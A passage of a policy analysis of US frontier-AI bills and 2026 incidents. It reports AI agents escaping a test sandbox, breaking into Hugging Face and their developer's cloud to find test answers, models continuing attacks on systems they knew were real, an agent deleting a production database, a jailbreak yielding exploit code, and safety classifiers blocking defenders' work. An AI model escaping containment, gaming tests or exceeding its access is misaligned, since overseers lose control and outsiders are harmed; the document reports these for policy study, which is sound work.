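The briefing took place on September 16. Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, an article for HuffPost Greece, reported that Hinton attended and warned on his way out that there was perhaps a year left to set limits. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, Hinton proposed a law requiring built-in shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because it might affect innovation. HuffPost Greece cautions that these summaries may contain errors, so the summary is weak evidence of what was said at the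 closed briefing.

Tegmark told Fox after the briefing that he wanted an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so the comparison suggests a test before release, like the one Amodei had requested three years earlier.

The parties did not agree on a bill after the briefing. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

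On November 24, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. According to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to Axios. They said that researchers had not found a technical way to control the most advanced systems. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

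These accounts deserve attention because insiders can know about models that outsiders have never seen. But they contained little that legislators could put in a bill. Coxon came closest by suggesting a pause, though without saying who would order it or what would end it.

In response, Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until the following year.

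## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and testing before release

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill for the kind of testing before release that Amodei had asked for in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers of the largest AI systems to give testers at the Department of Energy access to them, and would forbid the release of such a system until its developer cooperated.

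### Which systems and companies it covers

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second without pause, would need almost four months to reach that total. The high threshold is meant to cover frontier models and exclude routine commercial AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

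A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce. That could include a startup that downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it, even if the startup has never seen the original training data.

The bill is less clear about when the duties begin. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which suggests that the department could ask questions before a model exists. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that a model still in training does not yet qualify.

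### What companies must do

The energy secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program, which would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. They would try jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Outside experts would run their own assessments where feasible. The program would then send the developer a formal report on the risks it had found and recommend ways to contain them.

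Each developer would have to take part and give the secretary, on request, whatever the program needed. This may include the system's code, training data, weights and design details. With the weights, the department could run its own copy of the model instead of relying on a version the company had prepared for testing.

No one could deploy an advanced system without meeting those two duties. To deploy means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban covers both chatbot apps and published weights. The ban depends on the company's conduct as a whole, so a literal reading would prevent a developer that withheld the training data for one model from releasing a different one.

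A company that broke either rule would owe at least $1 million a day, even if its only offense was refusing to cooperate over a model that it never released. The minimum fine probably would not hurt the largest companies, though Biometric Update judged that it would. A year of minimum fines comes to $365 million. By Russell's figures, investors were putting about that much into startups pursuing human-level AI every day in 2023. The fine could be much larger, since the bill sets no maximum, but the bill gives no guidance on when it should be.

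### A test without a passing grade

The bill sets no safety criteria for models and gives the secretary no power to reject a model as unsafe. A company that has cooperated fully may release a model that did badly in testing. Some early coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" before consumers could use it.

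This follows from the sponsors' stated purpose of giving Congress test results on which to base later rules. The ban on deployment is there to make companies take part, but the bill never defines "participate". A secretary could reasonably decide that participating includes waiting for the tests to finish. It would be harder to argue that participating includes following the program's advice, since the bill describes the containment measures as "recommended".

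### What counts as loss of control

The tests would measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind of incident is a loss-of-control scenario, and any of seven behaviors is enough:

- acting contrary to instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules that designers or operators set;
- altering operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operating beyond its intended scope;
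- pursuing goals other than the intended ones;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last of these requires harm, and none requires that people be unable to stop the system. For example, a chatbot that writes 150 words when a user asked for 100 has acted contrary to its instructions.

This definition would be unworkable in a law that required a shutdown whenever control was lost. It does less harm here because it triggers no action and only determines what testers look for. But if testers counted every trivial lapse, every model would look almost certain to cause an incident, and the figures would be useless to Congress. To avoid this, the department would have to grade incidents by severity, which the bill does not require.

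Adverse incidents also include weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, such as by hiding what it can do. Testers can try to provoke these in a laboratory, but they have no similar way to test for a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is also on the list. A model's effect on jobs, for example, depends on how many employers buy it and what they do with it.

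### One model from training to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, after 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to sell access to it in June. The secretary requests the weights and code, and the company sends them. In one test, the red team gives the model a long office task that includes information that an administrator is about to turn it off, and checks whether it disables the shutdown command. In another, the red team uses jailbreaks to try to get help attacking a power company.

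The company's engineers have been using the model to write software since March. The bill allows this because the model has not left the company's custody. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) largely praised the bill but identified this as a gap. It recommended requiring companies to disclose information before training begins and before they use a system internally.

In May, the department reports that the model disabled the shutdown command in four of a hundred trials and that one jailbreak produced usable attack instructions. It recommends more safety training and closer monitoring. The company may follow this advice or release the model unchanged in June. If someone later sued, the company could hardly claim it didn't know of the danger, but the testing may be classified and the plaintiff might never see the report.

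The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not specify whether a company may release its system without the results.

Suppose that in August the model, by then in wide use, starts breaking into customers' computers. The bill would not let the secretary order it offline, and it would not require the company to report the break-ins or to have a way of turning the model off. The secretary could demand information, and if the company refused, continuing to sell access might count as unlawful deployment, which carries a fine that grows each day. But a company that answered every question could leave the model running. If it had published the weights in June, it also could no longer shut down copies that other people were running.

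Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has warned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", as Biometric Update reported. He wants Congress to combine it with reports of harmful incidents after release, so that the government can respond to them. S. 2938 has no such reporting system.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically and continuously. The licensing requirements could revive those in the senators' 2023 framework.

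Part of the plan concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and it could potentially improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Because the second characteristic requires only matching human performance, the definition could cover systems well below the level of intelligence that "superintelligence" usually suggests.

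The plan must assess whether the models tested could approach superintelligence, and set out options for government action if the tests reveal an imminent concern. A separate clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called this ominous, while MIRI's post welcomed it as a sign that the sponsors took the danger seriously. Hawley and Blumenthal have defended planning for extreme cases as a strength of the bill. The clause would not let the department seize anything, and nationalizing a company would almost certainly take another act of Congress.

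### Whether 10^26 still marks the frontier

All of these duties depend on a model crossing the computing threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records (reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

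If S. 2938 had been in force that year, Anthropic could have released most of its models without showing them to the department. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models had used "considerably less". It also points to a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions, so the conclusion does not depend on leaving that stage out.

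The bill might still have covered Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, noted that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that they had. Even so, the threshold would soon be outdated. Nesov estimated that new training methods had made each operation about three times as productive. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using those methods could now build an equally capable model with 10^26. That model would be exempt because the bill covers only systems that took more than 10^26 operations.

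There is still a good case for counting operations. A company can estimate the total before it starts training, and an inspector can check it against the company's records far more easily than anyone can settle whether a model is "dangerous". The alternatives have problems too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In Kaplan's data, however, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capability tests, with 137 against 149.

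Anthropic proposed considering together what a finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These criteria are closer to Congress's concerns than a count of operations is. But they would be circular as the trigger for a testing law, because the government would have to test a model to find out whether the law allowed the test. It would probably work better to keep the threshold based on operations, set it much lower, and exempt models that a short screening showed to be weak.

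S. 2938 makes that kind of correction difficult. The secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which must go through the same steps as a new bill. Smith's 2023 plan for infrastructure would have let regulators revise the class of covered systems. Hawley and Blumenthal left that decision to Congress, which limits what an unelected official can do to an industry but could leave the law tied to a figure from 2025.

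The bill also does not specify how to count computing power when a developer retrains an earlier model or trains a small model on a larger one's output. Either method could produce a very capable system while the latest round of training stayed well under the bill's threshold.

### Delay, secrets and the Energy Department

Reason objected that the bill would make developers spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of on staying ahead of foreign rivals. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The White House had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

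Ball's phrase overstates what the bill allows, since the secretary cannot block a company that cooperates. But his concern about delay is reasonable, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on requests for material. An official who disliked a model could hold it up for months without rejecting it. The department might also cause delays unintentionally, because the bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed. Letting the company go ahead after a fixed testing period would answer much of this objection.

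Hawley replied that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI". A memo from the sponsors contrasted their "common-sense" oversight with proposals for a hands-off approach. Neither reply covers how long a company might have to wait.

The government's access to secrets is a harder problem. The weights of a frontier model are among its developer's most valuable possessions, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safety brake. S. 2938 would let the department gather several companies' weights, making the department an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on how officials must store the weights or when they must delete them.

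Blumenthal argued for access on the grounds that companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe" and often lacked basic testing. That is a good reason for outsiders to examine a model, though not necessarily for the government to keep a copy. Testers could do much of their work on the company's machines, under supervision, and the bill would allow this because the secretary need not request everything on the list.

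The Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of secret national security research, so it could probably test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. It has much less experience with civil liberties or competition. Biometric Update expected industry and civil liberties groups to ask why the task should not go to a new independent commission, which would be closer to the oversight body in the senators' 2023 framework. The bill partly addresses this question by requiring the secretary's plan to suggest whether permanent oversight needs a new office or a new agency.

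Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, supported the bill from the start. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

### The request for a vote

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. According to Solender, who obtained the letter, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems.

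The incidents were a strong argument for testing, but the bill would not have covered all of them. In one that July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organization's network, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. OpenAI had not deployed anything as the bill defines the term, so the ban on deployment would not have applied. The department might have found the danger if it had asked for the models early enough, but nothing in S. 2938 would have required OpenAI to wait for the department.

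A day after news of the senators' letter broke, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate to ask for more. The coalition called for mandatory, independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or to the public, and for binding safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). S. 2938 would require evaluations, but only of the largest models, and it would leave the standards to a later law.

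The letters did not lead to a vote before the election. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a different remedy, upcoming legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

In June 2026, Legisletter, a site that tracks bills, still listed the latest action on S. 2938 as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, had pressed Smith in 2025 on the harm of requiring government approval in advance. If the bill lapses in January, the sponsors could change the threshold when they reintroduce it.

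## Two events of summer 2026 that shaped the shutdown bills

While S. 2938 was in committee, two events gave Congress real cases to debate. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Representative Lieu cited both events when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

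### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company would need a license "until further notice" to export either model anywhere in the world or transfer it to any "foreign person" (Bloomberg, 2026). Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

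Lutnick did not order Anthropic to turn the models off, and his restrictions did not apply to American users. But Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

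Customers lost access to Anthropic's two most capable models but kept the older ones. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that barring such staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

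### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause, however, was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

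If that is right, the order removed little danger, because anyone could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet that standard.

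### An export law used as a stop order

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters take effect without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation.

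Unlike exported chips, which physically leave the country, Anthropic's models stayed on its servers. But export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a "release", because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

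The government could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude that version. The House had already passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department withdrew its controls a week later.

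Whatever its legal basis, the letter worked like an emergency stop order. An official decided that a model was too risky, and by midnight nobody outside Anthropic could use it. But the export rules depend on who receives a technology and where, which is a poor guide to whether an AI system is dangerous. For example, the order applied to a French engineer working at Anthropic on a visa, but not to an American criminal with a Fable 5 account.

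The export rules also set no clear test for restoring access to Anthropic's models. On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Obernolte and Lieu later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

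Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the action before a House committee in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had invited developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler said that companies that did not do so now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which makes the process seem less voluntary.

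### How access came back

The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

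By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

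Lutnick said in a public post that the two sides had worked closely "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials, so the next company in this position would have little guidance.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a frontier model from customers worldwide within hours, but it does not show what would happen if a company refused. It also did not test the shutdown of a system acting on its own, because the concern was that people would misuse Fable 5. The order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running the models inside the company. A month later, OpenAI had to deal with a dangerous model that had no customers to cut off.

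### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

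OpenAI had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

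The test probably made this more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, some of which may be impossible. The agents had started leaving notes for one another in a shared software system, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

The agents' recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13, with about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform.

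### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort serious security alerts from routine ones. Its staff cut off the agents' access on July 13, then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

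OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In May, an internal team saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the shared software system and knocked it offline, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents reached the public internet the next day.

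OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the company's August technical report, an alert on July 19 led staff to investigate. That was six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion and three days after its public disclosure. On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests.

Shutting down the prototype took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference for the prototype and models derived from it. On July 29, nine days after containment began, it found and shut down another version from the same family. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down a model would accomplish little unless they also kept track of every copy.

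The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An off switch is much less dependable if the model can get into the systems that operate it.

None of this is strong evidence that a model would resist being turned off, because the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI also argues that its customer safeguards would have helped. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. That is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about internal testing, where companies sometimes deliberately remove such safeguards.

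*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

The export controls that Lutnick had used in June would probably have been useless here. OpenAI was not giving foreigners access to the prototype, and Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the public learned of it. State officials could investigate afterward, and in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

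### Anthropic, Meta and the response in Congress

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

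The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own, but only after it had broken in. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organizations it was able to contact had noticed any of this at the time.

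On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also hacked another company during a security test with Irregular. Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Meta whether its staff had monitored the test in real time and whether it had told any federal agency. In her letter (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026), she also called for federal standards for testing and containment and a duty to disclose such incidents.

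She described the three companies' cases as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior", but the cases had different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explained that configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, while OpenAI's agents broke out of containment. A routine check of the network connection might have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents. OpenAI needed stronger containment and staff willing to stop a test at the first serious warning.

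Citing the incidents, Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress had to pass his bill that year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill's definitions would determine whether it covers a model in internal testing.

Even a prompt shutdown has limits because, as a commentator told Computer Weekly, stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it during the hour or so before the site removed it. Turning off Mythos 5 during that hour would have left the software online.

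## The AI Kill Switch Act and what it requires

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to turn their systems off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after certain incidents. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend computer networks and infrastructure.

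Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argued that the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed why Congress should act. He wrote that Washington had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His bill lays out a procedure in advance, but its triggers are narrower than he describes and probably would not have covered either the June episode or the July breach.

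### The two coverage tests

The bill applies only if both the system and the company are large enough. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going US price of cloud computing. DHS determines that price, so a developer that owns its chips or rents them at a discount can't avoid the law by citing its own lower costs.

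The threshold is probably close to the 10^26 operations in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. At a quadrillion operations a second per chip, reaching that total takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $83 million at $3 per chip-hour.

Because the threshold is in dollars, developers could use twice as much computing power before the law applied if cloud prices halved. The bill does not specify whether DHS should use current prices or prices from when the developer built the model. If DHS used current prices, a model could fall below the threshold as computing got cheaper, without becoming any less dangerous. But the bill counts the computing power used to develop a system, which could include experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. The law might therefore cover some models whose final training run took fewer than 10^26 operations.

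A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar; and
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

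Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks the bill targets the developers of frontier models and the companies that first build systems on top of them. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she said this scope is broader than that of the state laws passed so far, but few companies would reach the revenue threshold. An ordinary business that uses software that includes ChatGPT would have little to worry about.

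The bill's requirements are less clear for companies that build products on another company's model. Suppose a software firm earns $600 million a year from a coding assistant that runs on another company's model. It can cut off its own customers, but it can't stop the model on the developer's servers, which is why Bhargava expects most of the burden to fall on the developer. The bill does not divide the duties between the two, so DHS would have to do that in its rules.

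The bill mostly does not cover open-weight models, because a company that only publishes weights for download is not offering a hosted service. DHS could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism", but even if it won that argument, the company could not shut down copies on other people's machines.

### What companies would have to build

Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring each covered entity to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

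- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as risky; and
- shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how shutting down a system differs from stopping inference. A sensible rule would require more for a shutdown, including ending training and internal use and checking that no copy is still running. OpenAI's experience in July shows why that check matters, since the company found another version of its prototype nine days after it began containment.

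DHS must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures that companies could match to the severity and urgency of a risk. A company might slow the system's responses, limit who can use it, reduce its computing power or disable one capability. The company might also suspend the system or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. DHS must weigh whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

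But DHS only has to consider these measures. It could decide that the four basic abilities are enough, in which case a company might be able to stop its model but not slow it down.

The bill does not require companies to practice using their switches, whereas Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required power grid operators to do so. The first full trial of a switch could therefore come during a real emergency. DHS would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary and due 90 days after the mandatory rule.

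The rule must also require a company to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is a long time for an AI system that can break into a network in hours. Because the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware, a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its systems closely. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws, which should make companies more candid, but outside researchers could learn little from the reports.

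The shutdown and reporting duties depend on the DHS rule, but the power to issue emergency orders does not. If DHS missed its deadline for the rule, it could order a company to turn off a model even though the company had no legal duty to be able to do so.

### What counts as a covered incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
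- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control: a system disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context" such as critical infrastructure, changes its safety restrictions without authorization, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

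Only the item about deaths and economic damage requires any harm to occur. This is one of the bill's strengths, because an agent that tampers with its off switch should cause concern even if engineers stop it in time. The sabotage item also does not specify who must interfere, so it could cover an employee who ignores a shutdown order to keep a profitable service running.

Loss of control is the vaguest item. As in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the definition can apply even when people are able to stop the system. In his op-ed, Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and later explained that it was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Whether the bill would cover that incident depends on whether fixing the mismatch was an unintended goal or only a bad way of pursuing an intended one, and on whether a company's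 database is a high-stakes context. The bill doesn't define either phrase.

Companies facing fines would probably report doubtful cases, and agents do surprising things every day. DHS could receive thousands of reports about minor mistakes and overlook the few that mattered. The risk of excessive orders is smaller, because any order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

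### An emergency order from day 0 to day 60

Suppose DHS learns that a widely used coding agent has been turning off security monitors on its customers' servers. The DHS secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, but neither can veto an order. The DHS secretary then determines that a covered incident has occurred and orders the developer to stop the agent from running code.

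- Day 0: The order takes effect. As soon as practicable, the developer must carry it out and confirm to DHS that it has done so. It must also notify operators and users, and preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did.
- Day 2: The developer has 48 hours from the order to ask DHS to reconsider. Its petition does not suspend the order.
- Day 7: If the developer petitioned at the last moment, DHS has five more days to decide. If DHS does not answer, the bill treats its silence as a refusal.
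- Day 60: This is the last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The 60 days run from the order itself, not from the decision on the petition.

The developer could go to court without waiting for DHS. The bill does not suspend the order during the court's review, but federal appeals courts can generally put an agency's order on hold while they consider a challenge. A company with a strong case would probably request a hold immediately.

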